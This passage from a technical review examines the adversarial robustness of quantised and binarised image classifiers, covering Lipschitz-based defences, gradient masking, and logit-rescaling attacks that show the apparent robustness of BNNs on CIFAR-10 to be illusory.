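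Other experiments found little or no loss of robustness. Bernhard and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with both weights and activations at 2, 3 or 4 bits. Under FGSM with a budget of 0.03, these networks had an accuracy of 17% to 19%, against 12% for the full-precision network. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed an average L2 change of 0.58 to fool the full-precision network and between 0.55 and 0.60 to fool the quantised ones. If rounding had amplified the attack much, clearly smaller changes should have been enough to fool the quantised networks.

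On ImageNet, *RobustMQ* (2023) reports that quantised ResNet-18 networks became more robust to small perturbations as the number of bits fell. Li and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10 with a budget of one grey level. Reducing the activations to 2 bits raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack by 33.47 points, compared with 7.31 points when only the weights were reduced to 2 bits. At eight grey levels, all their normally trained networks had close to zero accuracy. This could mean that rounding removes small changes but fails against larger ones, as Lin and colleagues argued, or that rounded activations make a weak attack fail more often. A review by Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner, *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), also found that plain quantisation sometimes reduces robustness and sometimes increases it.

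### Lipschitz constants

The standard way to limit how much a network can amplify a change is to limit its Lipschitz constant. For a function f, this is the smallest number k for which

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ k·‖x₁ − x₂‖

holds for every pair of inputs x₁ and x₂. A function with a constant of 3 can make two inputs at most three times as far apart. For a layer that only multiplies its input by a weight matrix, the constant in the L2 norm is the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector.

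When one layer feeds into another, the Lipschitz constant of the pair is at most the product of the two layers' constants. Over many layers, constants only slightly above 1 can therefore multiply to a large number. For 28 layers, the product is about 165 if each constant is 1.2 and about 0.24 if each is 0.95. The product is only an upper limit, because the direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer shrinks.

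The constant also gives a lower bound on the distortion needed to change the label. If the network's constant is k and the highest logit exceeds every other by at least g, no perturbation with an L2 norm below g/(√2·k) can change the label. The bound depends on the ratio of g to k, so halving all the logits would halve both and leave the network exactly as easy to fool.

### Defensive Quantization

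Lin and colleagues call their defence Defensive Quantization. It keeps the rounding but adds a penalty to the training loss:

(β/2)·Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²

The sum runs over the weight matrices W of all layers, I is the identity matrix, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If WᵀW equals I, W leaves the length of every vector unchanged, so its spectral norm is 1. The penalty pushes each layer towards this condition and takes much less computation than calculating spectral norms throughout training. A ResNet also adds shortcut values to a layer's output, which could raise the constant again, so the method replaces each of these sums with a weighted average.

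The table shows accuracy under the same FGSM attack as before:

| β | Full precision | 5 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 41.8% | 39.3% | 39.8% | 40.1% | 41.1% | 43.2% |
| 0.0006 | 45.7% | 44.6% | 43.9% | 43.8% | 47.9% | 48.3% |
| 0.001 | 49.1% | 51.8% | 49.8% | 51.3% | 50.4% | 51.3% |

With the strongest of these penalties, the 1-bit network's accuracy rose from 9.0% to 51.3% under attack and from 42.0% to 95.8% on unaltered images. At that strength, every quantised network beat the full-precision one, by 0.7 to 2.7 points. With weaker penalties, most still did slightly worse than full precision.

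The gain is much smaller under stronger attacks. Lin and colleagues tested a network with 1-bit activations and β = 0.002 against an ordinary full-precision network. At eight grey levels, Defensive Quantization raised accuracy from 39% to 53% under FGSM, but only from 1% to 4% under PGD. At two grey levels, it raised accuracy under PGD from 56% to 62%. When they made the PGD examples on a separate VGG-16 and transferred them, the defended network was less accurate than the ordinary one at eight grey levels (50% against 64%). They nevertheless write that the method consistently improves black-box robustness. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the defended network did slightly better than the ordinary one (60% against 58%).

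Defensive Quantization worked better when combined with adversarial training. Added to training on FGSM examples that start from a random step, it raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 43% to 50% under white-box PGD at eight grey levels, and from 91% to 92% under the transferred attack.

### Whether the defence confirms the explanation

If amplification causes the weakness, rounding should harm a network trained without the penalty and help one trained with a strong penalty. The results in the tables roughly fit this prediction. The best quantised network trails the full-precision network by 9.1 points without the penalty, and leads it by 1.4, 2.6 and 2.7 points as the penalty strength β increases.

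However, the penalty provides most of the benefit without rounding. It raised the full-precision network from 39.3% to 49.1%, and rounding the activations to 1 bit added another 2.2 points. The table has no error bars, so we can't tell whether a 2.2-point difference would appear again if the networks were retrained. Because penalties on the Lipschitz constant seem to help full-precision networks too, their success with quantised ones is weak evidence about what made those networks vulnerable.

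The penalty also made the networks easier to train. Courbariaux and colleagues reached about 90% on CIFAR-10 with both weights and activations binarised, so the plain 1-bit network's 42% suggests that its training had largely failed. Even the weakest penalty raised that figure to 95.2%, while it improved the full-precision network under attack by only 2.5 points. In a separate test, Lin and colleagues compared ReLU6 with a version capped at 1, which is mathematically equivalent if the neighbouring layers rescale their values. With 4-bit activations, the version capped at 1 was 0.92 points less accurate on unaltered images, and the penalty removed the difference. A network that has learned poorly may be easy to fool for reasons unrelated to amplification.

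A better test would use an attack stronger than FGSM to compare quantised networks that are equally accurate on unaltered images but amplify changes to different degrees. The tests of the 4- and 5-bit networks come closest, since those networks lost little or no accuracy on unaltered images, but the evidence that they were more vulnerable comes mainly from a one-step attack.

### Errors from rounding the weights

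Rounding the weights introduces an error that later layers can amplify even when nobody has altered the image. Song, Fallon and Li (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks*, separate this error from the effect of an attack. If rounding changes a layer's weights from W to W + ΔW and an attack changes its input from x to x + Δx, the layer's weighted sums change by

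W·Δx + ΔW·x + ΔW·Δx.

The term W·Δx is the change the attack would cause in the full-precision layer's output, ΔW·x is the rounding error on a clean image, and ΔW·Δx is the joint effect of the attack and the rounding. The analysis drops this last term as negligible and uses the Lipschitz constant of ΔW to measure how much error each layer adds.

Song, Ranjan and Li (2021), in *Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness*, used this measure to decide which layers should get more bits. They started from an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and attacked each version without access to its weights:

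| Weights | Unaltered images | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 87.27% | 86.10% |
| 3 bits in every layer | 19.84% | 19.20% |
| Extra bits in selected layers | 83.66% | 83.30% |

Rounding errors can ruin a network's accuracy, and a few extra bits in the right places can restore it. But PGD did not lower the accuracy of any of the three versions by much more than one point, so the collapse at 3 bits was a loss of accuracy on unattacked inputs, not a new vulnerability to attack.

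The formula is also hard to apply to BNNs. Replacing a random weight vector with its signs changes its direction by about 37°, so even with the best scaling factor the error is about 0.6 times as long as the original vector. This makes ΔW·Δx too large to ignore. More fundamentally, a BNN's binary weights don't approximate a more accurate W, since Helwegen and colleagues found that the real-valued copies used in training perform no better than the binary weights.

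### Why sign activations need a different calculation

A sign activation has no finite Lipschitz constant. If its threshold is zero, inputs of −0.001 and +0.001 differ by 0.002 but their outputs differ by 2, which is 1,000 times as much, and this ratio grows without limit as the inputs approach zero from opposite sides. Rounding to more levels has the same problem, but the jumps are smaller. Rounding can increase the difference between two values by up to one step. For activations between 0 and 6, a step is 0.19 at 5 bits and 6 at 1 bit. The Lipschitz argument therefore covers the smooth parts of a quantised network and becomes less useful as the steps get larger.

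Shang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz Continuity Retained Binary Neural Network*, nevertheless adapted the idea to true BNNs. For the sign function they used the Lipschitz constant of hard tanh, which replaces sign when gradients are computed during training. This constant is finite, but it describes hard tanh, not the function that the finished network computes.

They also tried spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, and report that it failed on BNNs. They blame the extreme sparsity of binary matrices, which is puzzling because a matrix of ±1 has no zeros. A simpler difficulty is that each row of a ±1 matrix with 1,000 columns has a length of √1,000, so the spectral norm is at least 31.6 whatever the signs are. Dividing the matrix by its norm reduces the norm to 1 but can't change the sign of any sum.

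Shang and colleagues instead added a penalty that keeps the spectral norms of the binary layers close to those of their real-valued copies, estimating the norms from the activations. On ImageNet, this raised the accuracy of a binary ResNet-18 from 58.1% to 59.6%. It also lowered the mean error on ImageNet-C, a set of images degraded by effects such as noise, blur and weather, from 89.2% to 84.9%. These effects were not chosen to fool the network, so we can't tell from this result whether the penalty helps against an attacker.

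### One per cent of flips in a random network

For sign activations, it is more useful to ask what share of units flips in the next layer when a share p flips in this one. We can calculate this exactly for a very wide network with random weights and thresholds of zero.

Write the activations of a layer before and after the change as two lists of ±1. If a share p of the entries differ, the correlation between the lists is 1 − 2p, and the angle between them as vectors is arccos(1 − 2p). A unit in the next layer outputs different signs for the two lists if its threshold surface, a randomly oriented hyperplane through the origin, passes between them. The chance of this is the angle divided by π, so the share of units that flip is

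arccos(1 − 2p)/π.

With p = 1%, the formula gives 6.4%. Applying it again gives 16% for the next layer and 26% for the one after. The share approaches 50%, at which point the activations no longer show that the two inputs were similar.

Ordinary ReLU units, which pass positive sums on unchanged and output zero otherwise, behave very differently. With random weights and no biases, a correlation of C between two inputs becomes (√(1 − C²) + C·(π − arccos C))/π in the next layer. The table follows two inputs with a correlation of 0.98 through both kinds of network. For ±1 activations, the normalised distance that Lin and colleagues measured equals 2√p:

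| Layers later | Sign units flipped | Normalised distance, sign | Normalised distance, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 6.4% | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 16% | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 26% | 1.03 | 0.19 |

The correlation stays near 0.98 in the ReLU network, rising slightly, but in the sign network it falls to 0.87, then 0.68, then 0.47.

Small changes grow the most relative to their size. When the fraction p of flipped units is small, the fraction that flips in the next layer is about 0.64·√p, so dividing the number of flips by 100 divides the effect by only 10. In a layer of 1,000 units, a single flip changes between 20 and 25 units in the next layer, depending on whether the weights are Gaussian or ±1. Rounding still removes a change too small to flip any unit, but in a wide random layer some units nearly always lie close enough to their thresholds to flip.

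Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2019), in *A Mean Field Theory of Quantized Deep Networks*, derived the same rule in terms of correlations. Mean-field theory treats the sums in a very wide layer as Gaussian, which lets us follow the correlation between two inputs from layer to layer. With sign activations and no biases, one layer turns a correlation of C into (2/π)·arcsin C. The slope of this function is infinite at C = 1, so two almost identical inputs separate abruptly. They also proved that the slope at C = 1 is infinite for every activation with a finite number of levels, so more bits weaken the effect but don't remove it.

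Blumenfeld and colleagues also calculated a depth scale, the number of layers over which a weak correlation shrinks by a factor of about 2.7. For sign activations it is less than 3 layers. Their approximate formula for evenly spaced levels gives roughly 9 layers for 2 bits, 26 for 3 bits and 85 for 4 bits. This agrees with the finding that amplification is more severe with fewer bits. They were studying which networks can be trained, and in their MNIST experiments, networks deeper than about six depth scales appeared untrainable.

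### What changes in a trained network

A trained network can't behave like this random one, because it has to give the same label to thousands of cat photographs that differ from each other far more than an image differs from its adversarial version. Training must therefore make the network insensitive to many differences between images.

Results with random noise show that 1-bit activations don't have to scramble a slightly altered image. Suppose an image's pixel values, on a scale of 0 to 1, have a standard deviation of 0.25, which is typical of CIFAR-10, and are shifted to have a mean of zero. Uniform noise of up to eight grey levels turns the vector of pixel values by about 4°. In a random sign network, this would flip about 2% of the units in the first layer, 10% in the second and 20% in the third. Yet noise of this size reduced the accuracy of the 28-layer network with 1-bit activations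 and Defensive Quantization only from 96% to 94%. That network had full-precision weights and a penalty against amplification, so a BNN might do worse.

Training can limit this growth by moving the sums away from the thresholds. In a random layer with 1,000 inputs of ±1, weights of ±1 and a threshold of zero, the sums have a standard deviation of about 32. Flipping ten inputs at random typically shifts a sum by about 6, so even a modest margin protects a unit from most random flips, and a margin above 20 protects it from any ten flips.

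An attacker tries to flip particular inputs rather than random ones. In the random layer, nearly half of the units have sums within 20 of the threshold, so well-chosen flips could switch almost any one of them, whereas random flips switch only 6.4%. The attacker can't switch them all at once, because different units require different flips and the attacker controls the activations only indirectly, by changing pixels. Even so, the random calculation, which overestimates the damage from noise, can underestimate the damage from a deliberate attack.

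The architecture also affects how a small change grows. Shortcut connections that carry real numbers let part of the signal bypass the sign units, and Blumenfeld and colleagues suggest that these connections can preserve correlations in networks that would otherwise be too deep to do so. Batch normalisation changes the thresholds and the spread of the sums, but they left it out of their analysis.

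Counting flips in a trained BNN would test the explanation directly. The test would compare, layer by layer, the share of activations that flip under an adversarial perturbation with the share that flip under random noise of the same size, and both with the curve for a random network. If adversarial flips multiplied from layer to layer while those caused by noise died out, amplification would be part of how the attack works. Showing that amplification makes BNNs easier to fool than full-precision networks would also require evidence that the normalised distance grows faster in the BNN than in a full-precision network of the same design and similar accuracy.

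## Why standard attacks made binarised networks look robust

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) reported in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* that, on MNIST, some of their BNNs withstood attacks that reduced full-precision networks to zero accuracy. This was unexpected if small changes grow from layer to layer, since that should make a BNN easy to attack. They suspected that gradient masking explained part of the result. In 2020, a small change to the attack removed almost all of the apparent robustness of a set of binarised CIFAR-10 networks.

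### The networks that resisted

Galloway and colleagues had two reasons to expect BNNs to be robust. Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear, and sign activations make a network much less linear. Galloway's group also suspected that whatever makes BNNs hard to train would make them hard to attack in many small steps, since training and these attacks both follow gradients.

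The networks all shared one convolutional design, with 64, 128 or 256 filters in the first layer and twice as many in each later layer. The first layer was always in full precision. In the plain binary network, the hidden layers had weights and activations of ±1. The scaled binary network also multiplied its hidden activations by a small learned number, to offset the large ±1 values. A stochastic version drew some of its weights at random each time it classified an image.

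Without any special training against attacks, the 256-filter networks had these accuracies under white-box FGSM:

| Network | Error on unaltered images | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 1.1% | 74% | 34% | 17% |
| Plain binary | 2.3% | 89% | 83% | 78% |
| Scaled binary | 1.2% | 73% | 37% | 16% |

The plain binary network looks far more robust than the other two, but the scaled network, which is just as binary, did no better than the full-precision network. If binarisation itself protected a network against FGSM, the scaled network should have benefited too.

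The results under the Carlini-Wagner attack were more impressive. The attack tried to turn each test image into each of the nine wrong digits, and after 100 iterations all but two of the full-precision networks had an accuracy of zero. The plain binary networks still had an accuracy of between 7% and 22%, depending on their size, and the stochastic ones between 46% and 71%. After 1,000 iterations, a plain binary network had an accuracy of 19% and the smallest stochastic one 38%. Those 1,000 iterations took about a hundred times as long as training the networks.

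### Signs that the attacks had failed

Galloway and colleagues also tried a transfer attack. They trained a small substitute network with 200 hidden units to imitate each target, starting from 150 images and adding altered copies that the target labelled. With 256 filters and ε = 0.3, FGSM gave these accuracies:

| Network | White-box FGSM | Transferred FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 17% | 73% |
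| Plain binary | 78% | 39% |
| Scaled binary | 16% | 54% |

The white-box attack was much more effective than the transfer attack against the full-precision and scaled networks, as expected when the attacker knows the weights, but much less effective against the plain binary network. A white-box attacker can ignore the weights and run the transfer attack, so the plain network's accuracy under the best attack is at most 39%. White-box FGSM therefore missed an adversarial example within the budget for at least half of the images that survived it.

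In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) list this reversal among the typical signs of gradient masking. Two more signs on their list appear in the MNIST results. One is that raising the perturbation limit, ε, barely helps the attacker. Tripling it lowered the plain binary network's accuracy by 11 points and the full-precision network's by 57. The other is that an attack with no perturbation limit fails to reach 100% success. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no limit, so in principle it could replace a 3 with a picture of a 7. A solution therefore always exists as long as the network recognises some image as a 7, and the 19% of cases left unsolved after 1,000 iterations must be failures of the search.

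On transferred examples, the plain binary network's accuracy was 39%, well below the full-precision network's 73%, but this doesn't prove that the binary network is weaker. An attacker who knows the full-precision network's weights can reduce its accuracy to 17%, and nobody knows how far an equally good attack would reduce the binary network's. On CIFAR-10, Galloway and colleagues transferred examples only to the full-precision and scaled networks, whose accuracies were nearly equal, at 22% and 21%.

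### Large logits

Galloway and colleagues proposed two causes for the masking. The first is the large size of the activations. Summing products of ±1 gives larger totals than summing the small values in an ordinary network, and they measured logits in the plain binary network with 64 filters that were about four times as large as those in the other two networks.

Large logits had already made an earlier defence, defensive distillation, look robust. It trains a network with its logits divided by a constant T, known as the temperature, and removes the division when the network is used. The logits are then T times as large as in training, so the probabilities come out almost exactly 0 or 1 and the gradient of the loss almost disappears. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the older attacks all failed on distilled networks with T = 100, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack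 succeeded every time. Raising T from 1 to 100 had no effect on the average distance to an adversarial example (the correlation was −0.05), so the defence had made adversarial examples harder to find without moving the decision boundary away from the images.

Binarisation can apparently do the same by accident. The learned number in the scaled network shrinks the activations again, and FGSM then works as well as it does on a full-precision network. The comparison isn't quite clean, because the plain and scaled networks were trained separately and may have different decision boundaries. A cleaner test would change only the logits of a trained network.

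### Jagged gradients and the logical AND

The second proposed cause concerns the direction of the gradient. To show it, Galloway and colleagues trained a tiny network to compute the logical AND of two inputs. The network had three hidden layers of two units each. They binarised only the middle layer, because binarising a layer next to the input or output would have made learning harder.

The binarised and full-precision networks both learned a reasonable decision boundary. They differed in the derivative of the output with respect to one of the inputs, which indicates how the output will respond if an attacker changes that input. In the binarised network, this derivative had sharp edges and peaks, and its shape kept changing during training. With four units per layer instead of two, it almost disappeared. An attacker using it to choose which input to change would find only two useful regions,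 with poor information about direction, and would then have to guess.

Galloway and colleagues thought this jaggedness explained why even scaled binary networks had an advantage under targeted attacks such as Carlini-Wagner, and that it would be harder to overcome than large logits. The experiment makes the idea plausible but doesn't measure how much jaggedness matters for images. With only two inputs, an attacker can't combine many weak signals the way PGD does over thousands of pixels and many steps.

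Athalye and colleagues found that steps and jumps alone offer little protection. They attacked a defence called thermometer encoding, which turns pixels into bits with fixed thresholds, much as weightless networks do. When the defence's designers attacked it by searching over the discrete values, the network kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031. Athalye and colleagues used the true encoding in the forward pass and a smooth approximation in the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0%. The straight-through estimator is a special case of this technique. Athalye and colleagues warn that each approximate gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations than usual, and that using the approximation in both passes works far worse.

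### Random weights

The stochastic networks did best under the Carlini-Wagner attack. They drew new weights in their third convolutional layer for every pass, including those the attacker used to compute gradients. Each weight was +1 with probability (w + 1)/2 and −1 otherwise, where w is the weight's real-valued copy from training. A weight with w = 0.30 therefore had a 65% chance of being +1 in each pass.

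Each step of an iterative attack builds on the last. If the weights change between steps, a direction that lowers the correct class's score in one step may not lower it in the next. Galloway and colleagues call this "a wild goose chase" and compare an attack of n steps to an attack on n different networks.

The attacker can estimate the average gradient over all possible draws of the weights, instead of trying to defeat one particular draw, by running the network several times on the same image and averaging the gradients. Random differences partly cancel out, so averaging ten independent runs reduces the noise to about a third of that in a single gradient. The part the gradients share remains, and it points towards changes to the image that work against most versions of the network at once.

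Athalye and colleagues used this method against stochastic activation pruning, a defence that randomly switches off units in a full-precision network. Its designers had tested it only with single gradient steps. When Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at every step, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at ε = 0.015 and to 0% at ε = 0.031. At ε = 0.031, accuracy stayed below 10% even when an attack counted as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

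Galloway and colleagues' network wasn't among the nine defences in that study, so the claim that averaging would defeat it is an inference, but their results support it. As the stochastic networks grew from 64 to 256 filters, their error on unaltered images fell from 8% to 3%, but their accuracy under attack also fell, from 71% to 46%. A sum over more random weights is steadier relative to its size, because the consistent part grows with the number of weights and the random part grows only with the square root of that number. The bigger networks were therefore probably less random, which would have made them both more accurate and easier to attack. A better decision boundary wouldn't obviously explain why the robustness shrank as the classifier improved.

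Random weights also made a BNN harder to attack in a later experiment. *Exploring the Back Alleys* (Tan, Elovici and Binder, 2019) attacked one BNN with fixed weights and one with random weights on MNIST, using correctly classified images and averaging each prediction of the random network over ten passes. An iterative version of FGSM with a budget of about 0.125 fooled the fixed network on every image and the random one on 59%. The Carlini-Wagner attack fooled them on 98% and 30%, respectively. Averaging predictions gives a steadier label but doesn't in itself give the attacker an averaged gradient, so these figures don't show how much of the gap would remain under an attack that averages gradients. The results for the fixed network do show that BNNs don't always mask their gradients and that an ordinary iterative attack can work on one.

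Adding random noise to the weights doesn't always improve robustness, even against weak attacks. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018) reports no significant gain from adding Gaussian noise to the weights of a full-precision CIFAR-10 network. That fits the explanation above, since an attack that takes only one step can't be thrown off between steps.

### Two factors in the gradient

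Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, carried out the cleaner test of large logits, and published the work at the AAAI conference in 2022. They began by splitting the gradient that an attack follows into two factors:

gradient of the loss = ψ · J.

J is the Jacobian, the table of how much each logit changes when each pixel changes. The error signal ψ is how much the loss changes when each logit changes. For the usual cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability, ψ is p − y, where p lists the predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 1, then p equals y, ψ is zero, and the attack receives no gradient, whatever J is.

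The probabilities come from the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Suppose there are ten classes and the correct logit leads each of the other nine by the same amount:

| Lead | Probability of the correct class | Entry of ψ for the correct class | Entry of ψ for each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.943 | −0.057 | 0.0064 |
| 20 | 0.99999998 | −1.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
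| 100 | 1 − 3.3 × 10⁻⁴³ | −3.3 × 10⁻⁴³ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

Making the logits four times as large, which takes the lead from 5 to 20, shrinks the error signal about three million times.

FGSM and PGD under an L∞ budget use only the gradient's sign, so a tiny gradient needn't stop them, but rounding to zero can. Just below 1, 32-bit numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. When the correct logit leads by 20, the computer therefore stores the correct class's probability as exactly 1, and that class's entry in the gradient with respect to the logits becomes exactly zero. The attack still gets a direction from the other nine classes, but that direction no longer takes into account how to lower the correct logit. With a lead of 100, the other entries also fall below the format's normal range. If they round to zero too, PGD stays wherever its random first step took it.

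The attacker can fix this by multiplying all the logits by a small positive constant β before computing the loss. With β = 0.05, a lead of 100 becomes a lead of 5, and the error signal returns to its value in the first row of the table. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number doesn't change which is highest, so every image keeps its label. Any adversarial example found this way therefore also fools the original network.

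This weakness isn't specific to BNNs. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) had already pointed out that rescaling the logits doesn't change which inputs are adversarial, but can reduce the gradient to zero and leave PGD stuck. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated this on another group's CIFAR-10 defence. The gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and PGD was ineffective until they divided the logits by a constant. They also proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss that doesn't depend on the logits' scale. It divides the difference between the correct class's logit and the largest other logit by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so any common factor cancels.

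### Choosing the constant

The rescaled gradient is ψ(β)·β·J. The error signal ψ(β) vanishes if β is too large, and β·J vanishes if β is close to zero. Gupta and Ajanthan give two methods for finding a value of β in between.

Network Jacobian scaling sets β to one over the average singular value of J, computed on 100 test images. The singular values are the factors by which J stretches changes in its main directions, so this scaling makes the average stretch 1. The average was 35.3 for a ResNet-18 with binary weights, which gives a β of about 0.028, and 8.09 for the full-precision ResNet-18, which gives about 0.12.

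The method then checks each image. If the correct class still has a probability of 99% or more, it multiplies the logits by a second constant,

−log(ρ/((d − 1)(1 − ρ)))/γ,

where d is the number of classes, γ is the gap between the highest and lowest logits, and ρ is the smallest error the attacker will accept, here 0.01. For ten classes this works out at 6.79/γ. The highest and lowest logits then differ by exactly 6.79. The leading class can be no more certain than if all nine others were at the bottom, and in that case its probability is 99%. The error signal therefore can't disappear. The choice of ρ hardly matters. For values between 0.00001 and 0.2, accuracy under attack never rose above 0.15% in the networks they tested.

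Hessian norm scaling instead chooses the β at which the gradient responds most strongly to a small change in the image. It tries 100 values for each image and keeps the one that maximises the size of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss. With only two classes and a network that is linear around the image, this size is proportional to β²·p·(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. It is zero when β is zero and shrinks towards zero again when β is large, because p approaches 1. It peaks when the rescaled lead is about 2.4, which makes p about 92%.

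Neither method adds much work. One FGSM example took 0.015 seconds with the original attack, 0.016 with Jacobian scaling and 0.093 with Hessian scaling.

### CIFAR-10 after rescaling

Gupta and Ajanthan tested two kinds of binarised network. In one, only the weights were binary. The other was a true BNN. They binarised every layer, including the first and last. The attack was PGD with 20 steps and an L∞ budget of 8/255, and the rescaled version used Jacobian scaling:

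| Network | Unaltered images | PGD | Rescaled PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 94.46% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 93.18% | 26.98% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 87.67% | 8.57% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16, full precision | 93.31% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 91.53% | 47.32% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 89.69% | 78.01% | 0.01% |

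Under ordinary PGD, the VGG-16 BNN looks like one of the most robust networks ever trained on CIFAR-10. PGD with rescaling reduces its accuracy to almost zero. Rescaling doesn't change the network's weights or predictions, so adversarial examples within the budget must already have existed for nearly every image.

Several other attacks on the same BNN lead to the same conclusion:

| Attack on the VGG-16 BNN | Accuracy left |
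|---|---|
| PGD | 78.01% |
| PGD, 20 random restarts | 59.26% |
| Square Attack, which uses no gradients | 16.67% |
| DeepFool | 12.12% |
| Auto-PGD, which sets its own step size, with the DLR loss | 0.38% |
| Brendel-Bethge attack, which starts from an adversarial image | 0.10% |
| Rescaled PGD | 0.01% |

Repeating PGD from 20 random starting points, a common precaution, still gave an estimated accuracy under attack of 59%. In tests on ResNet-18, no PGD step size brought the accuracy of the binarised networks to zero. The Brendel-Bethge attack was nearly as effective as the rescaled attack but took hours.

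The usual tests also showed the masking before rescaling. Gupta and Ajanthan found that additional PGD iterations did not help against a binarised ResNet-18, and that examples made on a full-precision network fooled it more often than white-box PGD did. One test missed the masking because accuracy fell as the perturbation budget grew. They attributed this to PGD's random first step, which does more damage with a larger budget even if the gradient is useless. Passing one such test is therefore poor evidence that an attack works.

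### Whether large logits explain everything

For networks with binary weights and ordinary activations, the explanation fits well. In a workshop version of *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, the same attacks appear for ResNet-18s binarised by four different training methods. Sorted by the average singular value of their Jacobians, they line up with their apparent robustness:

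| ResNet-18 | Average singular value | PGD | Rescaled PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 8.1 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| BinaryConnect | 16.1 | 4.40% | 0.00% |
| ProxQuant | 23.4 | 22.49% | 0.01% |
| Mirror descent | 35.3 | 26.98% | 0.00% |
| Proximal mean-field | 44.6 | 33.02% | 0.00% |

More images seemed to withstand PGD in networks whose logits responded more strongly to the pixels, and rescaling removed the difference. Five networks are a small sample, but the order is what we would expect if large logits caused the masking. Ordinary PGD with the scale-free DLR loss also reduced the mirror-descent network's accuracy under attack from 26.98% to 0.00% without rescaling.

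The average size of the error signal, on the other hand, was 0.0091 for the full-precision ResNet-18 and 0.0062 for the binary-weight one trained with mirror descent, which is too small a difference to explain why PGD fails on only one of them. An average doesn't show which images have a gradient of exactly zero. Gupta and Ajanthan also measured the L2 norm of the gradient's signs, which for a CIFAR-10 image is about 55 if no entry is zero and 0 if all are. The average was 55.5 for the full-precision network and 43.9 for the binary-weight one. If the entries of each image's gradient are either all nonzero or all zero, about one in five correctly classified images had no gradient. That would account for most, though not all, of the images that survived PGD.

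The apparent robustness of the BNN with binary activations is harder to explain, because vanishing gradients can't fully account for it. The network's true Jacobian is zero, so a substitute has to be computed with a method such as the straight-through estimator. This estimated Jacobian had an average singular value of only 1.1. The network's error signal was about as large as the full-precision network's, and its gradients had no exact zeros. Rescaling nevertheless reduced its accuracy under PGD from 8.57% to 0.03%, while the DLR loss reduced it only to 4.57%.

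Rescaling also changes the gradient's direction, which may be part of the explanation. Suppose the logits of two rival classes are 20 and 40 below that of the correct class. Softmax gives the nearer rival almost 500 million times as much weight, so the attack moves the input towards that class alone. Dividing the logits by 10 reduces the ratio to about 7, so the attack can also make progress towards the second rival. When a substitute gradient is only roughly right, having more than one class to aim for could help. No experiment has separated this effect from the others.

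Gupta and Ajanthan dismiss jagged gradients as a cause because BNNs can learn from scratch using the same gradients. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because training averages gradients over many images and thousands of updates, whereas an attacker has one image and perhaps 20 steps. Their results suggest that jaggedness still hinders short attacks. With the best rescaling, FGSM left the ResNet-18 BNN with 19% accuracy and the full-precision network with 5%. Under an L2 budget of 120/255, rescaled PGD left a ResNet-50 BNN with 6.7% and its full-precision counterpart with 0.1%. Under the L∞ budget, twenty steps were enough to overcome any remaining obstacle.

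The logits are less of a problem in BNNs that keep their last layer in full precision and use scaling factors. Gupta and Ajanthan saw no masking in ImageNet networks built this way, so unmodified attacks worked on them. Design choices that have little to do with binarisation can therefore affect whether a published result for a BNN suffers from masking.

Standard attacks can also make other networks look more robust than they are. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) reports "enormous robustness" to untargeted gradient-based attacks from training with a high softmax temperature. Gradient-based attacks alone can't establish whether such a gain is real, since defensive distillation also used a high temperature in training and produced the same apparent robustness.

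### Zero against zero

Under the rescaled attack, these binarised networks and the full-precision ones all score 0% adversarial accuracy at 8/255. The binarised networks are therefore not more robust at this budget, but the result doesn't show that they are less robust. Adversarial accuracy can't rank networks that all score 0%, since one might misclassify a typical image after a change of 1/255 and another only after a change of 6/255. Networks trained on adversarial examples keep some of their accuracy at 8/255 and so allow a finer comparison, but the training may account for part of any difference between them.

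Measuring the minimum distortion would settle the matter for ordinary networks if the method of measurement weren't open to the same error. Gupta and Ajanthan tried CLEVER, which samples gradients around an image to estimate a distance within which no adversarial example exists. For the ResNet-18 BNN, the estimate was 0.72 with the original logits, 0.28 with Hessian scaling and 3.16 with β fixed at 0.01. The true distance is the same in all three cases, because rescaling the logits doesn't move the boundary. Since the estimate varies elevenfold with the scale of the logits, we can't use it to determine whether binarisation brought the boundary closer.

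## What it costs to find an adversarial example

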